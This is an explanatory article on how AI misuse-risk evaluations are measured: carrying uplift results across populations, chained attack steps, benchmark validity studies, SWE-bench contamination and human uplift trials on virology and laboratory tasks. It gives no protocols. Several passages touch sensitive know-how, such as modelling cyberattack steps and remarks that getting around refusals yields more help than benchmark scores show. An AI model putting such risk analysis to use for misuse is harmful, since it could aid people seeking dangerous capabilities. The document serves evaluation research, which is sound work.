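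In a variation on the Los Angeles example, the researchers have no data on age and use language proficiency as a substitute. Proficiency doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome, but older people are more proficient. The researchers find that proficiency is higher in New York. If that is because New Yorkers are older, the effect may differ there and the Los Angeles result needs correcting. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. The data on proficiency, treatment and outcome can be identical in both cases, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim insist that transportability depends on causal knowledge and not on statistics alone.

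The same problem arises with the invented uplift figures. Researchers sort people into types with a questionnaire about laboratory experience. Among the study's participants, 90% of high scorers are skilled, so high scorers gain 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 = 36.5 points on average. In the deployment population, people exaggerate their experience more, so only half of the high scorers are skilled. Their true average gain is 22.5 points, but the formula would predict 36.5. To correct this error, the researchers would need a better test of skill, or a small study that compares questionnaire scores with actual skill in both populations, rather than more participants.

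Outcome scores can have the same fault when they are used to compare the two arms of a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length. If experts grade written plans, a plan written with a model and one written without might both get seven out of ten, although only one of the writers understands the plan well enough to carry it out. Counting living cells in a flask avoids most of this problem.

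### Rare successes

Suppose that none of the 153 people in a laboratory trial had finished the work. (In the trial by Hong and colleagues, nine did.) People like them might still be able to do it. If each person's chance of success is *p*, the probability that all 153 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁵³, which does not fall to 5% until *p* reaches about 2%. A success rate of 2% is therefore compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, after no events among *n* people, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

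If only 77 of the participants had the model, the upper limit on the success rate for that group is 3/77, or about 3.9%. At a rate of 2%, 200 of 10,000 people who tried would succeed. To lower the upper limit to one in 10,000, a trial would need 30,000 participants and no successes.

The rule also assumes that the participants are like a random draw from the population in question. The limit might be reasonable for students in one city. But it gives no information about a group that the trial excluded, because that group's rate could be 50% without making the observed result any less likely.

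### Chains of steps

Many harmful projects require a person to succeed at several steps in a row, but tests often cover each step separately. Suppose three independent steps have success rates of 50%, 40% and 30%. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%. If a model raises each rate by a fifth, to 60%, 48% and 36%, the overall chance rises to about 10.4%, an increase of 73%. An evaluator who saw only the modest improvement at each step could easily underestimate the combined effect.

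The combined effect can also be smaller than the effects on individual steps. If the model made the first two steps certain to succeed but didn't change the last, the overall chance of success would still be only 30%. If it raised the success rates of the first two steps by a fifth each but gave bad advice that halved the success rate of the last, the overall chance would fall to 4.3%, lower than without the model.

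Steps that a study leaves out matter for the same reason. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and did not test whether people could acquire materials or set up a laboratory. If only one person in ten could do this, with or without a model, the invented rates would fall from 6% and 10.4% to 0.6% and about 1.04%. The ratio between them would stay the same, so the relative effect would carry over to this harder setting, but the absolute effect would fall from 4.4 percentage points to about 0.4.

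Independence is usually false, because someone who is good at one laboratory task is more likely to be good at the next. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed success rates without a model of 53%, 58.5% and 42% for the three core steps. Multiplying these gives 13%, but the planners expected 18.8% to finish, since they assumed that success at cell culture and success at virus production go together. For people with a model they assumed 58%, 85.5% and 63%, which multiply to 31%, and they expected 40.4% to finish. Independence would thus have implied a 2.4-fold improvement, compared with about 2.1-fold in the plan. (Actual completion in both groups was far below either forecast.)

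If a model helps weaker people complete the first step, the people who reach the second step with a model will be weaker on average than those who reach it without one. The success rate at the second step may then be lower with the model than without it, even if the model helps everyone who attempts that step.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of cyberattack. They account for dependence between steps by estimating the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one, then multiplying those chances. They also allow for alternative methods within a step. If two methods work 40% and 30% of the time, independently, an attacker who can try both has a 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 58% chance of success, compared with at most 40% for an attacker who has time for only one.

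The same study connects tests to attacks by estimating how each step's success rate would change if an AI could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one kind of attack, and language models prompted to act as experts produced estimates at a larger scale. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for steps such as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, so they extrapolated from tests of other skills. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. But the method makes it easier to see which link between a score and an attack someone disputes. It also separates the chance of success from the number of attackers and how often they try, which a model may increase too.

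### When carrying over is easier

Some decisions don't require knowing the exact average uplift. In the invented example, every possible mix of skilled and unskilled users gives an average uplift between 5 and 40 points. A developer who would act only if the average exceeded 50 points could ignore the mix, as long as the uplift for each type of user stays the same.

Bounds can also account for a small group that the study missed. Suppose 5% of users are experts, and the other 95% have the average uplift of 8.5 points. If half of the experts would succeed without the model, the model can change the experts' success rate by at most 50 points in either direction. The overall uplift must lie between about 5.6 and 10.6 points. For the experts alone, however, the bound runs from −50 to +50 points and is useless, and questions about misuse are often about one small group like this.

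Further assumptions can narrow the range. Pearl and Bareinboim's conditions are for the worst case, in which any characteristic might change the effect, and they note that more results become transportable if some relationships are known to be monotonic or free of interactions. Uplift may not rise steadily with skill, however, because someone who already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points. It may well be greatest for people of intermediate skill, who can use the advice but would struggle without it. The figure for skilled users therefore may not be a minimum for experts.

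It is easier to judge whether a result will carry over to another population when we know the mechanism behind it. If a protocol works because it names the right reagent, it will work in any laboratory that has the reagent, since the chemistry doesn't depend on who does the experiment. But whether a user asks the right question or notices a wrong answer depends heavily on the user. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* therefore says such studies should aim to learn how uplift works and how different people interact with AI, rather than which populations show uplift. A study of students could then tell us about other people if it recorded where the students got stuck and why.

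Differences between users also matter less when the model performs most of the task. Suppose an AI agent lets skilled users succeed 92% of the time and unskilled users 90%. The success rate with the agent is then 91.6% in the study population from the earlier example and 90.2% in the deployment population, so it barely depends on the mix of users. Uplift carries over less exactly, at 73.6 and 79.2 points, because the two populations still differ in how often they succeed without the agent. Cyberattacks are closer to this case than laboratory work is, since software can carry out many of the steps. Most of the remaining variation is then between targets, and an evaluator would need to reweight the results by how well the attacked networks are defended.

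## Studies of the benchmarks themselves

Researchers can study construct validity without recruiting anyone to use a model. They can read benchmark papers to see how the designers defined and sampled what they meant to measure, or run many models on many benchmarks and check whether the scores correlate as the benchmarks' labels imply.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers on language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these for relevance, which left 522. Twenty-nine specialists then excluded 77 and answered a fixed list of questions about each of the remaining 445.

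| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the concept it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uses convenience sampling, alone or with other methods | 39.3% |
| Reports statistical tests or uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Of the definitions that authors gave, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore have either a contested definition or none.

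Convenience sampling means taking questions that are easy to obtain. It was the only method for 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several for another 27.0% (the paper's recommendations cite only the second figure). For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam. AIME forbids calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on those questions doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

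These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also recorded what authors reported, which is not quite the same as validity. A benchmark without a definition could still measure something well, and the 53.4% who offered evidence include authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they missed benchmarks published in specialised journals or released by companies without peer review. Many tests of dangerous capabilities fall into these groups, so the review gives little direct information about them.

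### Whether tests of the same concept agree

Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in a similar order and agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of something else. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned them into a method in 1959 and added that tests should not agree merely because they share a format.

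Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks under four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. They then removed four benchmarks that were too easy to separate the best models from the middling ones, and four on which a model's rank depended on how it formatted its answers. One of the latter four, a set of simple reasoning questions called bAbI, came with an instruction to reply with a single word. But 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

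For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Capability tests with the same label mostly agreed, but apart from tests of summarisation, they agreed just as well with capability tests that had a different label. A model's rank on a knowledge test predicted its rank on a reasoning test about as well as it predicted its rank on another knowledge test.

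Safety tests with the same label agreed much less, by 0.29 on average, and the correlations between tests of bias or of refusal were often close to zero or negative. This doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because fairness may have several unrelated parts, just as the Apgar score for newborn babies adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another. But a developer who reports one bias score cannot assume that another bias test would give a similar result.

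BBQ, a popular test of social bias, probably measures reasoning as well. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may reason badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their ranks on reasoning tests than with their ranks on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. OpenAI and Anthropic used BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they presented GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

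Using tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues also examined whether two benchmarks agreed more when they shared a concept or when they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that had to match a key, and free answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell slightly below zero.

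This is weaker evidence than it looks, because format and concept overlap heavily in these three groups. Language models graded nearly all the refusal tests and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests, so format could dominate the simpler comparison partly because reasoning and comprehension tests correlate with each other. The bias tests give better evidence. Several of them score race and gender bias separately. If they measured those two concepts, gender scores from two different tests should correlate more strongly than race and gender scores from the same test. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher for race and gender scores from the same test.

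One of the 56 benchmarks, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), measures a dangerous capability. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions in the sample, and the scoring rules counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so its score is a poor measure of what the model knows. The score might be a better guide to what an ordinary user would get by asking such questions directly, but someone who found a way around the refusals would get far more help than the score indicates.

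### Separating capability from model size

Tests of different capabilities might agree because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. The open models in the 56-benchmark study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Desai and colleagues did not correct for the larger models' advantage.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis at Oxford, builds construct validity into a statistical model. Psychologists use factor analysis to explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities, or latent factors. When researchers apply this method to language models, the largest factor tends to track model size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size. One variety, observational scaling laws, compresses benchmark scores into a few dimensions and predicts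 new scores from those. These laws don't account for measurement error, so mistakes caused by a benchmark's confusing instructions count as a lack of capability.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In simplified form, it has two equations:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + deviation

transformed score = Σ (loading × capability) + error

The deviation allows two models of the same size to differ in capability. The loadings measure how much each benchmark depends on each capability, and the error term accounts for the quirks of a particular benchmark. The transformation makes scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve that starts at the score a model would get by guessing.

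The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Ordinary factor analysis produced a single dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. The structured model produced three large factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning (in detecting sarcasm, for example), and keeping track of several steps. A version with the S-shaped transformation but no information about model size gave nearly the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the inclusion of size.

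Kearns tested prediction by estimating capabilities from 18 subtasks and using them to predict scores on the remaining one, repeating this for each subtask. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask to work out which capabilities that subtask depends on, then predicted the top 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. It beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from a single subtask, on reasoning about the order of events. Without that subtask, the averages would be about 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for observational scaling laws.

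Even a clear win would have shown only that the method works for a fairly easy kind of prediction. All 19 subtasks are multiple-choice parts of the same benchmark, and the method can predict stronger models' scores on a new task only if it has weaker models' scores on that task. Kearns concedes that the subtasks are contrived and provide little information about realistic situations.

Factor analysis can also reveal problems inside a single test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to individual questions in a bAbI task meant to measure basic deduction. A typical question states which animals fear which, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The questions fell into three clusters according to their answers. One cluster had the answer "sheep", another contained nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf", and the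 third combined "mouse" and "cat". Some models are apparently more likely to answer with certain animals, perhaps because people often fear wolves, and this affects their scores on a test of logic. An average score for the whole task would hide the problem.

### How scores change with the test set-up

A benchmark score applies to a model in a particular set-up, because evaluators choose the prompt, the tools and often the company that runs the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* measured the effect of several of these choices.

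Prompts made little difference on a simple test. The research group ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of the GPQA science test, with different prompts and output randomness settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few questions, the standard error of a score near 77% is about 3 percentage points, so chance could easily produce gaps of this size.

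Benchmark scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent by giving it instructions and access to tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. The interface through which a program connects to the model can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one.

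For open models, which many companies host, Epoch AI found that the choice of provider was the biggest source of variation in scores. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and others imposed lower length limits than they advertised. One ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning effort regardless of which of the three levels the evaluators requested. Some of the variation reflects unreliable service, because Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted any that still failed as wrong answers, which it would not normally do in its published scores.

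The computer the agent works on can also affect the result. Anthropic found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that use a command line, strict memory limits could end a run because of a momentary spike in memory use, even when the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

As with a cap on tokens, whether these are errors depends on what the score is for. If a hospital buys access from a provider that cuts off answers, its staff will get the same truncated answers, so the lower score may better predict how the model will perform for them. But if an attacker builds a better scaffold than the evaluators did, the attacker's version of the model will be more capable than the version the evaluators tested.

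### A contaminated benchmark

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training. SWE-bench Verified is a recent case. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) says that OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Its problems come from the public history of real software projects, so their solutions were also online. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, published by The Decoder, reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

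OpenAI also found that many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the company's audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed checks, which is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The Decoder mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark.

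The two faults make each other worse. Some checks require a detail of the original fix that the problem never mentions. A model that remembers the fix can pass such a check, but a skilled programmer who hasn't seen the fix will usually fail. If nobody could pass those 82 problems by skill alone, a perfect programmer with no memory of the fixes would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further gains might have reflected memory more than skill.

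OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. Models did become much better at programming in that time, but we can't tell from the pass rate how much of the rise was due to skill. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with checks for leaked answers, a list of hidden requirements and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems.

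A model can give dangerous help by repeating memorised answers. A novice who needs a particular laboratory protocol gets the same help from a model that has memorised it as from one that worked it out. Contamination is misleading when the novice's problem was not in the training data, because the score can then overstate the model's ability to solve new problems.

### What agreement between tests leaves open

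These studies correlate test scores across models, but their data don't include what people achieved with each model. Two tests could correlate perfectly and still be unrelated to users' results. A nomological network that contains only benchmark scores has the same limitation.

Agreement between tests becomes more useful once someone has studied users. Suppose test A correlates at 0.6 with users' results across a set of models, and tests A and B correlate at 0.9. The correlation between test B and users' results must then lie within

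0.9 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.6²))

which is a range from about 0.19 to 0.89. So test B would predict users' results at least weakly. But if the two tests correlate at only 0.7, the range runs from −0.15 to 0.99, and test B might not help at all.

Correlations also shrink when the models are similar in ability. Benchmark studies include both very weak and strong models, while release decisions usually concern a model close to the best available. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.9 across all models, and the leading models' scores on one test have a standard deviation only a quarter as large as that of all models. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout, the correlation among the leading models is about 0.46. Kearns found a related problem, as all three methods had larger errors on the top fifth of scores than on the scores used to fit them.

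The same benchmark scores can also correspond to very different results for different users. Suppose two models answer 60% and 80% of virology questions correctly. Trained biologists might succeed at a task 50% of the time with the weaker model and 70% with the stronger one, while novices succeed 5% of the time with either. The scores in a study of benchmarks would be the same whichever group used the models.

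Some developers of agent benchmarks have a language model play the user. *Measurement Without Validity* describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using the shop-assistant tasks from tau-bench. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Agents did consistently worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the gap grew with the customer's age.

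## Biology tests answered by novices with a model

Researchers can measure what people achieve with a model more directly by giving them a benchmark's questions and letting some of them consult the model. If people with the model score lower than the model does alone, different questions or scoring can't explain the gap, because both stay the same. Researchers have tried this with several biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

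### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the test in April 2025. SecureBio says the test measures practical virology knowledge, especially for troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This includes tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by working in a lab, and visual knowledge, so many questions come with an image. The test covers methods that could be used for either research or misuse but leaves out general molecular biology.

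AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that accompanied the release, reports that the developers made the 322 questions with 57 expert virologists. The virologists often drew on problems from their own experiments and tried to write questions that a search engine would not easily answer. For the human baseline, experts answered questions from their own sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed. They averaged 22.1%, according to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. Even GPT-4o, which is about a year older than o3, beat 53%.

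The expert score is low partly because of the scoring rule. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Suppose a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. They will get the whole question right only about 23% of the time (0.78⁶). Someone who judges each statement correctly 87% of the time will get the whole question right about 43% of the time. So o3 could have scored twice as high as the experts with a modest advantage on each statement.

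Scores have risen since then but remain below the maximum. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore them all. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* had found that models scored close to the maximum on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, but not on this one.

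SecureBio released a revised version of the test with 279 questions in July 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for the 107 questions that don't need images. Experts scored 21.1% on these, and the best of the 13 open models in the comparison, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with scores on the original test, but they show that anyone can now download a model that does far better than experts on this kind of question.

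The AI Frontiers commentary called the test a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability. It argued from the original results that, if hundreds of millions of people could get these skills from models, the probability of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude. That argument assumes that people using a model get roughly the performance it showed on the benchmark. SecureBio's own researchers have since tried to test such assumptions. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes the organisation's work as moving from whether a model knows biology towards whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

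### A trial with 57 novices

The largest study of novices answering these tests is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which Donoughe also worked on. The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. "In silico" means that all the work took place on a computer. The study's two cohorts had different designs, so it is closer to two experiments than one.

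Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film answered questions over two months. They alternated between having models and having only the internet, so each person's results with models could be compared with their own results without them. The questions came from six sets: the Virology Capabilities Test, three other SecureBio tests, a test of practical research skills called LAB-Bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

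The other 47 people had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most completed a single task. These tasks came from two further sets: three biological coding problems and a long virology design exercise. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a virology test question to 13 hours for the design exercise.

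People in the internet-only condition had to avoid AI summaries in search results. Those with models could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and several others, and compare the models' answers. On 37.5% of tasks, they also used a tool that searched the web and wrote research reports.

Across all the tasks, after statistical adjustment, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This ratio compares the odds of a right answer, which are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%. Accuracy with a model was therefore about 3.5 times as high, not 4.16 times as Zhang and colleagues describe it. The ends of the confidence interval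 correspond to accuracies of 12% and 27%.

The two measures differ little here because right answers were rare. For someone who already gets half the questions right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate. The odds ratio is therefore awkward to apply to another population. For experts who score 22%, it would predict 54%, a gain of 32 percentage points instead of 13. The trial gives no reason to believe that experts' odds would rise by the same factor.

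On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Novices with models also did better on a measure of how close each answer came to the right set of statements, so the strict scoring does not fully explain the gap. They outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, including virology, where experts averaged 22.2%. The exception was molecular biology, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with models 25.3%. But the experts could not use models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Experts with models and as much time as the novices might well have beaten both groups.

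The design exercise was the only task set on which models didn't help. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups received the published paper the exercise was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned a literature search into a reading task. If they are right, models may greatly help people who don't know where to look but add little for people who already have the right source. But only about 15 people did the exercise, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

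### Models alone against novices with models

Novices with models often scored lower than the models did without them.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3, all 322 questions) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) |
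| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |

A participant could have pasted every question into o3, submitted its answers and, over many questions, scored about as well as o3. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from what people did instead, such as choosing a weaker model, asking a worse question or overruling a correct answer. Under the scoring rule, changing one correct judgement out of six makes the whole answer wrong.

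The participants' notes fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues had language models classify the notes with the experimental condition hidden. In 83% of cases with models, people had tried to verify a model's answers, and in 52% they expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust. (Zhang and colleagues report these as shares of participants, but the percentages only fit a total of 77, so some of the 57 people must be counted more than once.) People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking answers can lower a novice's score if the novice can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

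Comparing novices with the best model is partly unfair to the novices, because the best model is known only after someone has marked the answers. A novice who doesn't know which model is best might expect to do about as well as the average model. But this doesn't explain the whole gap between novices and the best model, because novices beat the models' average on only two or three of the eight task sets.

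A model's own score can therefore overstate what novices will achieve with it, even when the test is valid. On the virology test, internet-only novices scored 5.1% and o3 scored 43.8%, a gap of 38.7 points. Novices with access to models scored 22.6 points higher than the internet-only group, which is a little under 60% of that gap. A forecast that people with access to o3 would score as well as o3 would have been 16 points too high. This calculation is rough because the novices saw only 60 questions from the test and used several models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro handling a third of their messages.

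Using that 60% as a correction factor would be risky, because the share depends on people's habits as well as on the model. Multiplying GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 60% gives a predicted novice score of about 34%. If users learn to trust a good model more, their scores could approach the model's without any change to the model or the test. Someone planning an attack could also copy the model's answers, in which case the average novice's reluctance to do so would offer no protection.

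On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with models outscored even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that working back and forth with models helps on open-ended questions. The evidence is thin, because the study used only 18 questions from that exam, and five right answers out of 18 would give a score of 27.8%. The researchers also stopped collecting data on that exam early because some participants discovered that the questions were posted in full online.

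### How far the trial's results extend

The virology result comes from only ten people. Each answered many questions, which makes the estimate for those ten more precise but doesn't make them more representative of anyone else. Most of those who worked on the written questions were hourly staff, and some of the study's participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so ordinary novices might get less out of the same models.

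The label "novice" is also a little imprecise, because the researchers relied on self-reported backgrounds. One participant in the internet-only condition mentioned drawing on past laboratory work to answer a LAB-Bench question.

Nobody was blinded to the condition, because a chatbot can't be replaced with a convincing placebo. People without a model may have made less effort, especially as their pay didn't depend on their scores, and this would exaggerate the uplift. After each task, the researchers even asked the internet-only group which obstacles a model might have helped them overcome. The alternating design could have shrunk the uplift, because people may have learned some virology from a model and used it on a later question without one. The researchers also could not rule out that people secretly used AI tools outside the study's platform, which would shrink the uplift too.

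Claude Opus 4 became available about halfway through the study, although only 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. More importantly, participants chose freely among models, so the trial measured the effect of access to a selection of mid-2025 models, and a developer can't use it to estimate how much uplift any one of them provides.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain away a rise from 5.1% to 27.7% in the same ten people. But they make it uncertain how large the effect is and how much other people would gain.

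The claim about safeguards is weaker. Zhang and colleagues say that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards. But they measured whether participants' notes mentioned trouble with refusals, and participants could have had trouble without mentioning it. The virology test also leaves out overtly hazardous material, so its questions may not have triggered many safeguards. On the long design exercise, two of the four models that the researchers tested without participants refused most or all of the prompts.

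### Earlier trials with written tasks

Trials before this one had mostly found little or no uplift. Gupta and colleagues compare such studies in their July 2026 paper. The first was a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information relevant to misuse, but it had no control group. RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic then ran trials that compared people with and without a model. The table shows those trials and two from 2026 that also involved no laboratory work.

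| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | no significant difference in the viability of attack plans (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | at most a mild gain from GPT-4, not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | no significant gain from Claude 3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per condition | scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
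| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | odds ratio of 4.16 for accuracy |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 139 non-experts in the biology part | no material gain in biological attack plans |

(The text of the July 2026 paper says that OpenAI's trial and Anthropic's first one had no control groups, but its own table lists both as controlled.)

These results are weak evidence of a trend from no uplift with the models of 2023 to a large uplift with those of 2025. Models certainly improved over that period, but the early trials were too small to rule out a useful effect. With 15 teams split between conditions, RAND could have detected only a very large difference. In OpenAI's trial, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. If those differences are real, people who already knew some biology got more out of GPT-4 than people who knew less. Anthropic's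 2025 ratios come from about ten people per condition, and the comparison lists no statistical test for them.

The trials also measured different things. RAND and Gupta et al. asked people to write plans, which experts graded, while most of the questions in the novice trial had a fixed answer key. Someone with only a search engine can often write a plan that earns a middling grade, which leaves a model less room to improve the result than on the virology test, where such a person scores 5%.

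The biology result from Gupta and colleagues is evidence that better models don't explain everything. Their participants used a then-unreleased frontier model in six-hour sessions, and the comparison group had an ordinary search engine. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological plans written with the model. Yet for both plans written from scratch and revised plans, no biological measure met the study's standard for material uplift, which was a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale. So a model can give some users expert-level instruction without making the average plan much better than one based on a web search.

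The choice of task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model, even among tasks done entirely at a desk. Laboratory work differs from both kinds of desk task, and Hong and colleagues found no clear rise in the share of novices who finished their laboratory tasks.

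## Laboratory trials with novices

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether a model's score predicts a person's success in the laboratory. Some people took its nearly equal completion rates as proof that text can't teach laboratory work, while others thought that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. The completion rates can't settle this, but the researchers also kept the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, from which we can trace where many participants went wrong.

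### How the trial worked

The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It had 39 four-hour sessions, and participants were not allowed to research the tasks between sessions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to a group. The group with models could then use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The researchers chose these companies because their models did best on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The researchers also had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so those filters can't explain the result.

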